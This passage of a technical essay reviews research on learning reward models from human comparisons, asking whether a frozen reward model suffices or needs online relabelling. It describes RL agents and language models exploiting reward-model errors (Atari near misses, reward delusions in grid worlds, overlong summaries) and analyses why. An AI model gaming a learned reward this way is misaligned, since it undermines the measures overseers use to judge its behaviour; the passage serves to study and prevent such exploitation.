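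Online labelling corrects exploits that the agent uses often but can miss occasional ones, because new labels are sparse. By the end of a run, the schedule provides only about five comparisons per round. These cover ten random clips, or 17 seconds out of nearly two hours of play. An exploit that takes up half of the agent's time is almost certain to appear in those clips, while one that takes up 1% has about a 10% chance.

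This helps to explain how the loopholes persisted through a full run. If the original agent had spent long stretches on near misses, the training data would still have contained the ties and losses from those clips at the end. Presumably its near misses were never frequent enough for that. It may have occasionally missed a spider before hitting it, without having any reason to keep missing.

The new agent may have made a habit of this because it took a different path. It started with different random weights and received the finished model's rewards from the beginning, so it could have come across near misses at a stage when the original agent was doing something else. Or it may just have had more time. The original agent might have found the same loophole if the experimenters had stopped providing labels and let it play for another 930 hours.

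The two explanations have different practical consequences. If the path is what matters, a developer could stop labelling once an agent plays well and keep training that agent, as long as nobody reuses the reward model for another one. If time is what matters, continuing to train the original agent would be unsafe too. To tell the explanations apart, Ibarz and colleagues would have had to also keep training the original agent on the frozen reward model, and they do not report doing so.

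### Lasting exploitation and temporary drops

Agents also exploited the reward model when labels were collected online. Ibarz and colleagues saw runs in which the true score dropped while the predicted return rose, especially when some labels were wrong, but these drops were temporary. They found "persistent" reward hacking only when the feedback was frozen. They take this as evidence that human feedback throughout training is effective at preventing reward hacking in Atari.

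The temporary drops are arguably better evidence for online labelling than the frozen runs. A frozen run that collapses shows what happens without new labels, but not that new labels would have helped. In a temporary drop, the agent starts to exploit the reward model and then stops while labels are coming in. This isn't conclusive, since Ibarz and colleagues don't trace any recovery to particular labels. The most direct test would have been to resume labelling in one of the collapsed runs and see whether the true score recovered.

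The conclusion also depends on what counts as reward hacking. In Private Eye, agents trained with online labels but no automatic labels did worse than agents that only imitated the expert, and Ibarz and colleagues call the effect of the preference feedback "seriously damaging". They don't say whether those agents were exploiting the reward model or had just learned from a poor one. With human labellers, some agents settled into useless behaviour, but Ibarz and colleagues attribute this mainly to what the labellers had rewarded. Online labelling did not always lead to good play, so the conclusion is only that agents did not exploit the model's errors for long when the labels reflected the true reward.

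The evidence for this well-known collapse is limited. The learning curves show one run for each of three games, and Ibarz and colleagues don't report how much the frozen runs varied. An official reviewer of their paper, apparently looking at an earlier version of these curves, thought they could mean the approach was "really problematic" and asked whether the true return at the end was still acceptable. In the published caption, Ibarz and colleagues stress that training on a frozen model is contrary to their method. The bar chart shows that the frozen runs' final scores in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye were far below those of the online agents.

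Ibarz and colleagues had added all three games because they are hard to explore. There was no such collapse in the six games that Christiano and colleagues had also used. A finished reward model can therefore fail badly with a new agent, but in this experiment it did so in a minority of games.

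## The case that a reward model trained once can be enough

A frozen reward model need only be accurate where the agent goes. Suppose that, once the scales match, a frozen model is never off by more than $\varepsilon$ in any state that the agent could learn to visit. A policy's discounted predicted return then differs from its true return by at most $\varepsilon(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = \varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Write $J$ for the true return, $\hat J$ for the predicted return, $\hat\pi$ for the policy that does best on the reward model and $\pi^*$ for the policy that does best on the real task. Then

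$$J(\hat\pi) \ge \hat J(\hat\pi) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} \ge \hat J(\pi^*) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} \ge J(\pi^*) - \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent loses at most 2 in discounted return, compared with the 100 it would collect by earning a reward of 1 at every step. This bound holds regardless of when people gave the labels. Something close to this condition may have held in the six Atari games where freezing a finished model caused no large loss. Agents whose labels stop partway through training also rely on this condition.

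A developer can try to meet the condition either by collecting labels on everything the agent might do or by training the agent to stay within the behavior that the labels cover.

### Ranked demonstrations

Brown and colleagues widen the labels. Their method, T-REX (trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation), works as follows:

1. Someone supplies about a dozen recordings of whole episodes, at different levels of skill, and ranks them from worst to best.
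2. A program cuts thousands of pairs of clips out of the recordings. In each pair, it labels the clip from the higher-ranked episode as better.
3. The reward model trains on these labels with the Bradley–Terry formula and then stays frozen.
4. A new agent trains from scratch on the reward model, with nothing to hold it near the recordings.

Ranking twelve episodes gives $12 \times 11 / 2 = 66$ comparisons, from which the program made 6,000 clip pairs for most Atari games. Many of these pairs are labelled wrongly, because a bad episode can contain a good stretch. For most of the games, the clip from the better episode also never came from an earlier point in play than the clip from the worse one, which favours reward models whose output grows as the game progresses.

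The recordings came from an agent that was learning on the true reward, saved at regular intervals. Like the early labels in the 2017 ablation, they all existed before the new agent started, but they showed a range of skill. The range could be low. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the best of the nine worst recordings covered a distance of 12.5. The T-REX agent covered 46.9, and an agent trained on the true reward 199. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the corresponding distances were 3.7, 15.1 and 15.9. (The robots also received the benchmark's standard penalty for effort, which on its own did not make them move forward.)

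The Atari scores below come from the best of three T-REX runs. The last column repeats the scores Ibarz and colleagues obtained with thousands of online labels. Their agents had much better demonstrations and a different learning algorithm, so the comparison is rough.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Online labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 4,100 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 85 |
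| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 1,200 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 35,000 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 19 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 14,000 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 500 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | – |

The T-REX agents beat the best demonstration in seven games out of eight, and the agents with online labels did so in three out of seven. This is the best evidence that labels collected early can still be useful. Early labels work when what separates bad play from mediocre play also separates good play from excellent play. In Breakout, the reward model gave its lowest output to a screen with an intact wall and its highest to one with many bricks gone, and fewer bricks is better at every level of skill. In Space Invaders, it gave its highest output to a screen with every alien destroyed, which none of the demonstrations had achieved.

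In Pong, the pattern changes once the agent is good enough to win. Brown and colleagues found that the reward model had come to prefer long games without a clear win or loss. This preference fitted the rankings because even the best demonstration lost by six points, and a longer losing game is presumably often a better one. It is wrong for an agent that can win. The endless volleys of 2017 had a similar cause, although those labels came from a much narrower range of play.

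On Ant, a four-legged robot, the T-REX agent covered a distance of 7.3, although its demonstrations reached 54.6 and an agent trained on the true reward reached 182. T-REX scored 0 in Hero, which is also one of the three games in which a new agent did badly when trained on a finished reward model. The difficulty of exploring can't explain that score, because the demonstrator had reached 13,235 by learning from the true reward with the same algorithm. With recordings of human novices, T-REX beat the best novice in Q*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball. It scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, where the best novice scored 2,600, and there the difficulty of exploring may well be the cause.

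### Keeping the agent inside the data

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent instead learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and doesn't act in the environment until training is over. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, by Daniel Shin, Anca Dragan and Daniel Brown, trains a reward model from comparisons in this setting. A program picks the pairs of recorded clips on which several reward models disagree most, and a labeller compares the clips in each pair. The reward model then assigns a reward to every recorded step, and a policy trains on the recordings with these rewards.

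Most of their experiments train the policy with advantage-weighted regression, which copies recorded actions but copies the better ones more. It adjusts the policy $\pi$ to maximise

$$\sum \log \pi(a \mid s) \, \exp\!\left( \frac{R - V(s)}{\beta} \right),$$

where the sum runs over recorded states and actions, $R$ is the predicted return that followed the action, $V(s)$ is the average predicted return from that state, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy favours good actions. If $\beta = 1$, an action that turned out 1 better than average counts 2.7 times as much as an average action, and one that turned out 1 worse counts 0.37 times as much. An action that nobody recorded doesn't appear in the sum, so it gains nothing from a wildly wrong reward. The agent has little opportunity to find loopholes that the recordings don't already contain.

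A policy that stays inside the data can still learn a behaviour that no recording shows in full, but the data have to cover the pieces of that behaviour. In one experiment, the recordings showed a point moving between random places in an open maze, and none contained a full lap. After one of the researchers made comparisons, the policy circled the maze counter-clockwise indefinitely, joining pieces of different recordings. In another experiment, a cart with a hinged pole had moved at random in 1,000 recordings. The pole was upright, with the cart in view, for an average of 23 steps out of 200 in the recordings and 111 under the trained policy.

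In the smaller of two standard mazes, training with a reward model learned from only 15 comparisons did nearly as well as training on the true reward for all one million recorded steps. In the larger maze it did not, and Shin and colleagues suggest that comparing paths is a poor way to teach a task in which the destination matters more than the path.

However, good results in this setting can be very weak evidence that the reward model is good. When Shin and colleagues gave every step the same constant reward, a Hopper agent trained on medium-quality recordings scored 1,193, against 1,152 with the true reward. This happens because the formula sets every weight to 1 when every predicted return equals the average, so the policy copies the data. In the larger maze, where the recordings head for random destinations, a constant reward scored 31 against 135. Good results therefore count in favor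 of frozen reward models only on tasks like this maze, where a constant reward does poorly.

Li and Cheng (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, show that offline agents can perform well and safely on many benchmarks even when the reward is the negative of the true one. The algorithms are pessimistic about anything outside the data, so the agent has a long-run incentive to stay where it has data, and common datasets offer few ways to do that except behaving well. This supports freezing the reward model, since an agent that tolerates a reversed reward should also tolerate a slightly wrong one. But much of the safety then comes from how the data was chosen.

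A softer restriction lets the agent act freely and charges it for moving away from a trusted policy. Developers of language models use such a penalty to keep a model near its starting point. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, asked whether a penalty of any size could block exploitation without also blocking improvement. They took four small grid games with a loophole in the observed reward and trained a safe policy, an exploiting policy and a good policy that had access to the true reward. The penalised objective is the observed return $J$ minus $\lambda D$, where $D$ measures how differently a policy behaves from the safe one. The good policy beats the safe policy only if

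$$\lambda < \frac{J_{\text{good}} - J_{\text{safe}}}{D_{\text{good}}},$$

and, when the exploiting policy has strayed farther than the good one, the good policy beats it only if

$$\lambda > \frac{J_{\text{exploit}} - J_{\text{good}}}{D_{\text{exploit}} - D_{\text{good}}}.$$

Suppose the good policy gains 4 over the safe one at a distance of 2, while the exploiting policy gains another 10 at a distance of 4. Then $\lambda$ would have to be both below 2 and above 5, which is impossible. With one way of turning the learned values into policies, Opryshko and colleagues found a workable $\lambda$ in all ten runs of one game but in none of the ten runs of each of the other three. With another way, they found one in 0% to 60% of the runs, depending on the game and the distance measure.

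So a penalty protects a frozen reward best when good behaviour lies close to the trusted behaviour. Agnihotri (2025) similarly concludes in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* that, in a simpler setting where each decision stands alone, the best results require online learning when the reference policy is far from the optimal one.

### Labelling behaviour that no agent has performed

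In the robot experiments with success classifiers, the most useful questions concerned the states to which the reward model gave the highest scores, and an agent had to find those states first. A program can search for them instead. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, call this approach ReQueST, for reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization:

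1. A program records random behaviour and trains a simulator on it, a neural network that predicts what each action leads to.
2. With the simulator, it composes behaviour that maximises the predicted reward, minimises it, makes several reward models disagree, or differs as much as possible from anything already labelled.
3. A user marks each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and the reward model retrains. The second and third steps repeat until the user is satisfied.
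4. The reward model stays fixed, and an agent uses it to plan in the real environment.

Leike and colleagues had proposed asking people about hypothetical situations. The behaviour with the highest predicted reward is what an agent exploiting the reward model would do. ReQueST therefore retrains the reward model many times on optimized behaviour, as online labelling does. According to the ReQueST paper, people can finish this work before an agent acts in the real environment.

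One task was to steer a point to a goal region without entering a trap. The point started in the lower left corner during training and in the upper right corner, near the trap, during testing. The first reward-maximising queries clustered in the upper right corner, past the goal. The initial demonstrations moved up and right from neutral states to good ones, and the reward model had extrapolated that states farther up and right were even better. A simulated user labelled those states neutral, which corrected the error before an agent could act on it.

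Reddy and colleagues compared this with labels from ordinary rollouts, in which an agent optimised for the current reward model in the training environment. Those agents rarely went near the trap, so their reward models detected none of the unsafe states. In the test, the agents never completed the task and ended in the trap 75% of the time. The ReQueST model detected every unsafe state, and its agent avoided them all.

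But Reddy and colleagues chose the two starting points to create this difference. When the agent started in the same place as in training, ReQueST did no better than ordinary rollouts, and sometimes worse. The same happened in handwritten digit classification. Ordinary rollouts collect labels in the states the agent visits, which is ideal if it will keep visiting them. But in a car-racing game, ReQueST did better even though the start didn't change between training and test, mostly because ordinary rollouts lacked variety and rarely showed the car off the road. All of these labels came from simulated users, and each result is based on three runs.

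Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tested ReQueST with human contractors in a three-dimensional arena, where the agent had to eat apples without falling off the edge. Contractors spent 160 hours carefully exploring the arena to provide data for the simulator. One or two of them then spent ten hours drawing reward curves over 700 short clips, of which the last 200 showed behaviour with extreme predicted rewards. The final agent ate two apples out of three. A conventional agent trained on the true reward ate all three, but fell more than 900 times before it learned to avoid the edge. Even counting the contractors' falls, ReQueST led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls.

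The reward model in this experiment had a flaw that labels alone did not fix. The contractors drew higher rewards when the agent was closer to an apple, so the best policy would have been to stand beside an apple and never eat it. The near misses in Atari were similar, because success used up the opportunity to earn more reward. Rahtz and colleagues anticipated the problem and added a bonus of 100 whenever the predicted reward was high and then dropped sharply, as it does when an apple disappears. Their agent also planned by sampling 128 random action sequences and following the best, which is a much weaker search for errors in the reward model than 50 million steps of training.

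### When freezing keeps bad rewards out

Opryshko and colleagues (2026) directly tested a reward model trained once. Their paper is mainly about a safeguard that checks each new piece of experience before an agent learns from it. To see how much the safeguard contributes, they removed it and kept only a frozen reward model, a baseline called Freeze RM.

The tasks were the four grid games and three MuJoCo robots (Reacher, Ant and HalfCheetah), all with a spurious bonus or some other loophole. In Reacher, for example, the arm earned an extra 50 points for keeping its tip in one small region for 15 steps. The reward model was trained on observed rewards rather than comparisons, and its data contained no exploitation. The grid game data came from versions without the loophole, and the robot data came from random actions, which hardly ever trigger the bonus. The reward model then stayed fixed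 while the agent continued learning from its output in the full task.

Freeze RM matched agents trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks: Box Moving, Rocks and Diamonds, and all three robot tasks. Opryshko and colleagues conclude that a reward model trained on the initial data is often enough, but that it fails where those data don't capture the true reward.

In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut runs through a forbidden cell. A supervisor was always present in the initial data but only half of the time in the full task, and nine of the ten Freeze RM runs did worse than the worst run on the true reward. In Tomato Watering, a bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato. The initial data contained no bucket, and with the frozen model the observed return rose far above what real watering could earn while the true performance dropped.

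Ant counts among the successes, but in one of its ten runs the agent drove the predicted return far above any possible true return, and its true performance collapsed. The other nine runs did not fail this way, so the average barely moved, but a developer who trained only one agent could have had the bad run.

These results favour freezing for a reason that doesn't carry over directly to human labels. The new data in these tasks were corrupt, and a reward model that kept training on the observed reward would have learned to predict the bonus. Online labelling is supposed to supply better information over time, so the experiment doesn't compare freezing with retraining on good labels. The reward model also received an exact reward for each step, which carries far more information than a comparison of two clips. That may be partly why random behaviour was enough for the robots here, when comparisons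 of an untrained policy's behaviour worked so poorly in 2017.

Researchers still freeze reward models trained on human comparisons. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) collected 350 comparisons of a simulated off-road vehicle's routes, with reasons such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". They trained the reward model to predict both the choice and the reasons, then froze it. The clips came from trained policies and planners, so the labels covered competent driving from the beginning.

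The agent received the environment's reward, which was positive for reaching the goal and negative for collisions, plus the learned reward with a weight of 0.1 or 0.2. An agent that exploited the learned part at the expense of driving to the goal would have lost most of its reward. With the environment reward alone, 67.5% of test drives succeeded. Adding a frozen model trained only on the choices left success at 65% to 67%. Models that also trained on the reasons, or with a penalty on large and jumpy rewards, raised it to between 68% and 82%. A frozen reward model can thus improve performance on a task that already has a usable reward, which is much easier than replacing that reward altogether.

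### Checking the coverage before training

All of these methods need some assurance that the labels cover what the agent will do. Testing the reward model on held-out comparisons is a weak check, because the clips are like those it trained on. The T-REX model for Pong could have passed such a test, because preferring long games was a good rule for the games in its data. Brown and colleagues instead plotted predicted against true returns for episodes far better than the demonstrations. The two agreed well in five Atari games, and the agent beat its demonstrator in all five. They agreed less well in Pong, Hero and Q\*bert. But the plot requires expert episodes and the true reward, which a developer who needs a learned reward usually lacks. It would also have been misleading for Q\*bert, where the agent reached 40 times the best demonstration despite the weaker agreement, having learned to score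 repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge.

With offline training, a developer can at least inspect the recordings in advance. But a state can appear in them without anyone having judged it, because 15 comparisons have to represent a million steps. Rahtz and colleagues also point out that without a simulator, running such an agent in the real world may be the only way to learn how safe it is.

ReQueST comes closest to a real check, because the user sees the behaviour that the reward model rates highest before an agent pursues it. The search for that behaviour can only cover what the learned simulator can represent. In the car-racing game, Reddy and colleagues had to limit the search to realistic sequences, because freer optimization produced clips that a user could not interpret. Rahtz and colleagues add that a person has to be able to recognise the unsafe states, which may not be possible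 with future systems that tamper with their rewards in ways people can't see.

All ten Ant runs followed the same procedure, so trusting the procedure would not have helped a developer identify the one that collapsed. A developer could train a trial agent on the frozen model in a simulator and have people watch how it behaves. If the agent turned out to exploit the model, they would have to label its behaviour and retrain the model, which is online labelling with a later start for the real agent.

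## The case that retraining fixes the reward only near the current agent

A trial agent can also show how good a reward model is once people have finished labelling. McKinney and colleagues argue that the original agent can't show this, however well it performs. While the two train together, each batch of labels corrects the reward model around the agent's current behaviour. Each version of the reward model only has to move the agent in roughly the right direction, because the next batch of labels can correct small errors. The agent can therefore learn to behave well even if no single version of the reward model would have taught it to.

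The relearning test checks whether the final version of the reward model could have trained the agent without the earlier versions. Ibarz and colleagues ran an early form of the test on Atari games, using one reward model per game. McKinney and colleagues repeated it over many runs and varied how they trained the reward model.

### Better agents, worse reward models

The main experiment used HalfCheetah, where the true reward combines forward speed with a penalty for effort. A synthetic labeller compared 2,000 pairs of randomly chosen 50-step clips, spread evenly over 50 rounds. McKinney and colleagues varied only the training budget, the total number of steps the agent took while the reward model was learning. It ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps, or 20,000 to 160,000 per round. For each budget, they trained ten reward models, froze them, and trained five new agents on each.

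The original agents did better with larger budgets, as expected. New agents trained with the resulting reward models did worse as the budget grew, and did worst at the budget that produced the best original agents.

McKinney and colleagues suspect that the labels were concentrated on good behaviour. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent needs 400,000 steps to learn to run. With a budget of 1 million steps, it learns to run after 20 rounds, and 800 of the 2,000 comparisons show it learning. With a budget of 8 million, it learns to run during the third round, so at most 120 comparisons show it learning, and nearly all the others are between two clips of competent running. In an example dataset from an 8-million-step run, the clips did cluster at high true rewards, while those from a 1-million-step run covered the range of rewards more evenly.

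Comparing two fast runs shows what makes a fast run faster, but a new agent starts by thrashing about and needs a reward that is higher for thrashing that is closer to running. The reward model therefore failed for beginners, even though the labels arrived throughout training, as advocates of online labelling recommend. The reward model in the 2017 ablation had the opposite problem. All of its labels came from clumsy behaviour, and it failed once the agent improved.

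The explanation is plausible, but McKinney and colleagues offer it as a hypothesis. Their experiment changed the step budget, which affects both the mix of clips and how hard the agent optimizes each version of the reward model before the next labels arrive. A direct test would have kept the budget at 8 million steps and replaced some comparisons of good running with comparisons of bad running.

It is also unclear how the new agents failed. They may have found behaviour that the reward model overrated, like the near misses in Atari. Or the reward model may have given beginners so little guidance that they never learned to collect much predicted reward. Predicted returns would help distinguish these failures, since they would be high in the first case and low in the second, but the published learning curves show only the true returns.

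The budget had no such effect in a much simpler task, where the agent started in one corner of a 10 by 10 grid and earned a reward of 10 for reaching another. Both the original and the new agents improved with more training and then levelled off, with the new agents slightly ahead. McKinney and colleagues also measured the EPIC distance between the learned and true rewards, which compares two reward functions while ignoring differences in scale and certain other differences that can't affect which policy is best. That distance began to grow after 400,000 steps, so the reward model was getting worse by this measure, but the new agents' performance didn't fall.

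McKinney and colleagues suggest that agents in such a small world either find the best policy for the current reward model or fail to explore at all, which makes a gradual decline unlikely. The null result also means that the trend in HalfCheetah, the only robot task they tested, may not hold in other environments.

### A wall with a gap in it

A second grid shows more clearly how a reward model can be good enough for one agent and disastrous for another. The "stay inside" environment has 20 by 20 cells, and a wall with a two-cell gap divides it into an inside half and an outside half. The agent earns reward for staying inside. Because the original agents mostly stayed there, the 2,500 comparisons contained little about the outside.

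The reward model was a small neural network whose input was a list of numbers, one per cell, with a 1 for the agent's current cell and 0 for the rest. This input doesn't mark neighbouring cells as similar, so the output for a cell that never appears in the labels depends largely on the network's random initial weights. Some of the roughly 200 outside cells therefore get a high reward by chance. McKinney and colleagues call these "reward delusions". If one outside cell has a higher reward than every inside cell, the best policy under the model is to walk out through the gap to that cell and stay there.

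The original agent could miss such a cell because it learned by trial and error, so the reward in a cell it never entered couldn't affect what it learned. For the new agent, McKinney and colleagues instead calculated a near-optimal policy for the frozen model directly, which takes account of every cell. Poor training therefore can't explain a low score, as it might have in the HalfCheetah result.

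In 20 runs with a single network as the reward model, some new agents did much better than the original agents, but almost as many did much worse, with true returns near zero. McKinney and colleagues then used an ensemble of five networks, each trained on its own random resample of the comparisons, and averaged their normalised outputs. With the ensemble, every new agent did at least as well as its original. The original agents performed about the same with one network as with five.

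That last detail may explain why the 2017 ablation revealed so little about ensembles. Christiano and colleagues compared an ensemble of three networks with a single network, but they measured only the agent that trained alongside the reward model. In the stay-inside grid, an experimenter who looked only at that agent would have concluded that four of the five networks were unnecessary.

### What averaging can and can't remove

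Averaging helps because networks that make different random errors are unlikely to overrate the same cell. Suppose each of $J$ networks has errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of two networks have an average correlation of $\rho$. The variance of the averaged error is

$$v = \sigma^2 \left( \frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho \right).$$

With five networks and unrelated errors, $v$ is a fifth of $\sigma^2$. But an agent looks for the highest predicted reward, which favours the largest errors over typical ones. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) bounds the resulting overestimate when a program picks the best-scoring of $K$ candidates. If the errors average zero and very large ones are about as rare as in a bell curve, the winner's score exceeds its true quality by at most $\sqrt{2v \log K}$ on average.

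They had language-model outputs in mind, but the arithmetic also applies to a choice among 200 unvisited cells. The bound is about $3.3\sigma$ for one network and $1.5\sigma$ for five with uncorrelated errors. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, five networks lower the bound only to $2.5\sigma$, and adding more cannot lower it below $2.3\sigma$.

The stay-inside grid is close to the best case for an ensemble, because the errors in unvisited cells came mostly from random starting weights, which differ between networks. The near misses in Atari probably wouldn't average out so well. The mistimed rewards behind them fitted almost all of the labels, so any network trained on that data would tend to make the same mistake. Ibarz and colleagues didn't test this, because they used a single network.

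Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found similar evidence in language models in *Helping or Herding?*. For each task and model size, they pretrained five networks on general text from different random seeds, then trained each five times on the task's labels to produce 25 reward models. These were about equally accurate on held-out data, but they disagreed more and more as a language model was trained to maximise the score of one of them. An ensemble of five reduced the exploitation of reward model errors, and reduced it more when its members came from different pretraining runs than when they shared one.

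The ensemble didn't end the exploitation, because all five members sometimes made the same mistake. Language models trained on an ensemble still produced overlong summaries or relied on formulaic answer formats. A developer can't find these shared errors by checking where the members disagree. As Afrin and Shihab point out, adding the same error to every member's score leaves the differences between the scores unchanged, so detecting the error requires an outside measure of quality.

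An ensemble therefore makes a reward model safer where there are no labels and the networks' predictions are guesses, but it doesn't replace labels where the data are misleading.

### Old labels and forgetting

The reward models in HalfCheetah had too few labels on early behaviour. A reward model can also lose what it learned from early labels if later training leaves them out.

In *FLoRA*, Marta, Holk and colleagues (2025) studied how to change a robot's style without making it worse at its task, starting from a working reward model and policy. In one simulation, a robot arm that could already close a drawer had to learn to approach it from the right. A synthetic labeller gave 200 new comparisons, judging clips on task and style together. When the researchers retrained the whole reward model on these comparisons alone, it gave high rewards only in a narrow region of states. The arm learned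 to avoid the left side, but could end up pushing the table instead of the drawer. The researchers call this "catastrophic reward forgetting".

They compared ordinary retraining with two remedies. Co-training uses the old comparisons along with the new ones. FLoRA, their own method, freezes the old network's weights and trains a small addition to each hidden layer. If a layer has a 256-by-256 table of weights $W$, the adapted layer uses $W + BA$, where $B$ is 256 by 16 and $A$ is 16 by 256. FLoRA therefore trains 8,192 numbers for that layer instead of 65,536. Because $B$ starts at zero, the reward model is unchanged when training begins.

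The table gives the average return on the original task over five runs, for the smaller of the two label budgets Marta and colleagues tried.

| Task | New labels | New labels only | Old and new labels | FLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close drawer | 200 | 2,971 | 2,432 | 3,576 |
| Press button | 200 | 210 | 1,035 | 1,044 |
| Press button behind wall | 200 | 393 | 952 | 1,134 |
| Walker | 50 | 328 | 561 | 482 |
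| Cheetah | 20 | 210 | 294 | 429 |
| Quadruped | 50 | 99 | 123 | 166 |

Keeping the old labels preserved more of the original task in five cases out of six, and with the larger budget it did so in all six. The drawer is the exception, although the runs varied so much there that the difference may be chance. FLoRA usually did better still, without needing the old labels at all. On a real four-legged robot that had to follow a person while staying on one side, retraining on new labels alone succeeded in 10% of 20 trials and FLoRA in 65%. (A third remedy, which generates extra labels automatically, reached 75% but came close to hitting the person much more often.)

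These experiments changed what the labeller wanted, whereas in ordinary online labelling the task stays the same. The mechanism should apply there too, because a neural network shares its weights between all states. Fitting it to a narrow set of clips can therefore change its output for states that those clips don't contain.

In their Atari runs, Christiano and colleagues kept only the latest labels, so by the end they had discarded every comparison of an untrained agent's play. That may be sensible for the current agent, and there is a case for going further and labelling only recent behaviour. But it seems a poor way to prepare a reward model for a new, untrained agent. Christiano and colleagues never trained a new agent on a finished reward model, so their experiments couldn't have shown whether this was a problem.

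Keeping every label isn't sufficient either. McKinney and colleagues kept them all in HalfCheetah, as Ibarz and colleagues had in Atari, but some new agents still did badly in both. Old labels can have little influence when recent ones greatly outnumber them.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) reports a more encouraging result with a design that avoids both problems. The method starts from a flawed hand-written reward and learns a correction from comparisons. Each comparison sets an episode from the current policy against one from a fixed reference policy, and all comparisons are kept, so the labels can't all come from the current policy's behaviour. In the relearning test on simulated motorway traffic, pandemic restrictions and insulin dosing, the new policies came close to the best achievable return in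 all three.

With much longer training, performance held steady or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks but got worse in insulin dosing. The Atari runs left open whether new agents fail because they take a different path or because they have more time to find errors. In the insulin task, extra time caused harm but a different random start did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues advise training a new policy for only as many steps as the policies took while the reward was being repaired. The hand-written part of the reward probably contributed to the good results, since it still gives sensible guidance in many states that the comparisons never covered.

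### When a policy is all anyone needs

One reply is that most people want a robot that runs, so if the original agent behaves well, they can keep it and delete the reward model. McKinney and colleagues accept this for someone who only needs a policy that works passably in the exact training environment. But they object to calling the result reward learning. They describe it as learning a policy from preferences, with the reward model as a useful aid.

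For the backflip or an Atari game, the reply seems right, and the objection is mostly about wording. The reply even reverses the practical lesson of the HalfCheetah experiment. A developer who wants only the policy should choose the largest training budget, because the agents trained with it ran best.

The reply fails when somebody wants to reuse the reward model, perhaps with a better training algorithm or a larger policy network. The stay-inside grid is a small example, because the calculated policy was in effect a stronger optimizer than the agent that had trained alongside the model, and it found errors that the agent had missed. A new robot body raises the same difficulty. McKinney and colleagues didn't test one, but a runner with a longer leg or a weaker motor would stumble in ways that the original never did, and nobody would have labelled those stumbles. If the new body had a different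 set of joints, the HalfCheetah reward model couldn't accept its readings as input.

A reward model that passes the relearning test can still fail when the environment changes. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* describes a grid in which an agent received a reward of 1 for moving onto a goal block, which the agent then hid from view. The researchers trained a reward model directly on the true rewards from an expert's play. When they fed it made-up screens, it gave about 1 if no goal block was visible and about 0 if one was. New agents trained on this reward model in the grid did almost exactly as well as agents trained on the true reward, even after the researchers added a second goal. But if the grid also contained an object that removed every goal block, an agent trained on this reward model would head for that object and receive no true reward.

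## Why frozen reward models fail

A frozen reward model can fail because the agent moves to states that the labels never covered, or because the model learned the wrong rule from the labeled states. Missing coverage explains the endless Pong volleys of 2017, since the early clips contained almost no won points. The near misses in Hero and Montezuma's Revenge are harder to attribute to one cause. The labels for those games covered skilled play but seldom distinguished a hit from the moment before it.

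New labels on the agent's current behaviour should fill a gap in the reward model's training data, but a model that has learned the wrong rule may learn it again when it is retrained.

### A bound for the current policy

Hu and colleagues derive a bound that shows how much coverage matters. The bound concerns an action's value, which is its expected discounted return. This value is $Q$ under the true reward and $Q_{\hat r}$ under the reward model, and $\hat Q$ is the training algorithm's estimate of $Q_{\hat r}$. The average size of the reward model's error is $\bar\varepsilon$, and the average gap between $\hat Q$ and $Q_{\hat r}$ is $\alpha$, both taken over the states and actions that the current policy visits.

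Call the average gap between $Q$ and $Q_{\hat r}$ $X$. The reward at the present step contributes at most $\bar\varepsilon$ to it. Everything afterwards contributes the same gap one step later, discounted by $\gamma$. So

$$X \le \bar\varepsilon + \gamma X, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad X \le \frac{\bar\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

Adding the algorithm's own error gives the full bound:

$$\text{average } |Q - \hat Q| \;\le\; \frac{\bar\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha.$$

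The derivation assumes that the gap has the same average one step later. This is true if another step of the policy leaves its state distribution unchanged, as when a robot has settled into a regular gait. The assumption isn't needed to bound the error in the return from the start of an episode. If the average $\bar\varepsilon$ gives later visits less weight, using the same discounting as the return, the predicted and true returns differ by at most $\bar\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

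The argument for freezing requires the reward model's error to be at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere the agent could learn to go. Here the error only has to be small on average over one policy's behaviour, so the bound does not guarantee a small error under the policy the agent learns next.

### One error under two policies

Suppose one state makes up 0.1% of the labelled data, and the reward model overestimates its reward by 5 but is correct everywhere else. The average error on the data is $0.001 \times 5 = 0.005$. If the current policy visits states in the same proportions and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is $0.005/0.01 = 0.5$, ignoring $\alpha$.

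If the agent then learns to spend 80% of its time in that state, the average error becomes $0.8 \times 5 = 4$ and the bound becomes 400, even though the reward model hasn't changed. In this example, the predicted return exceeds the true return by the full 400 because every error is an overestimate.

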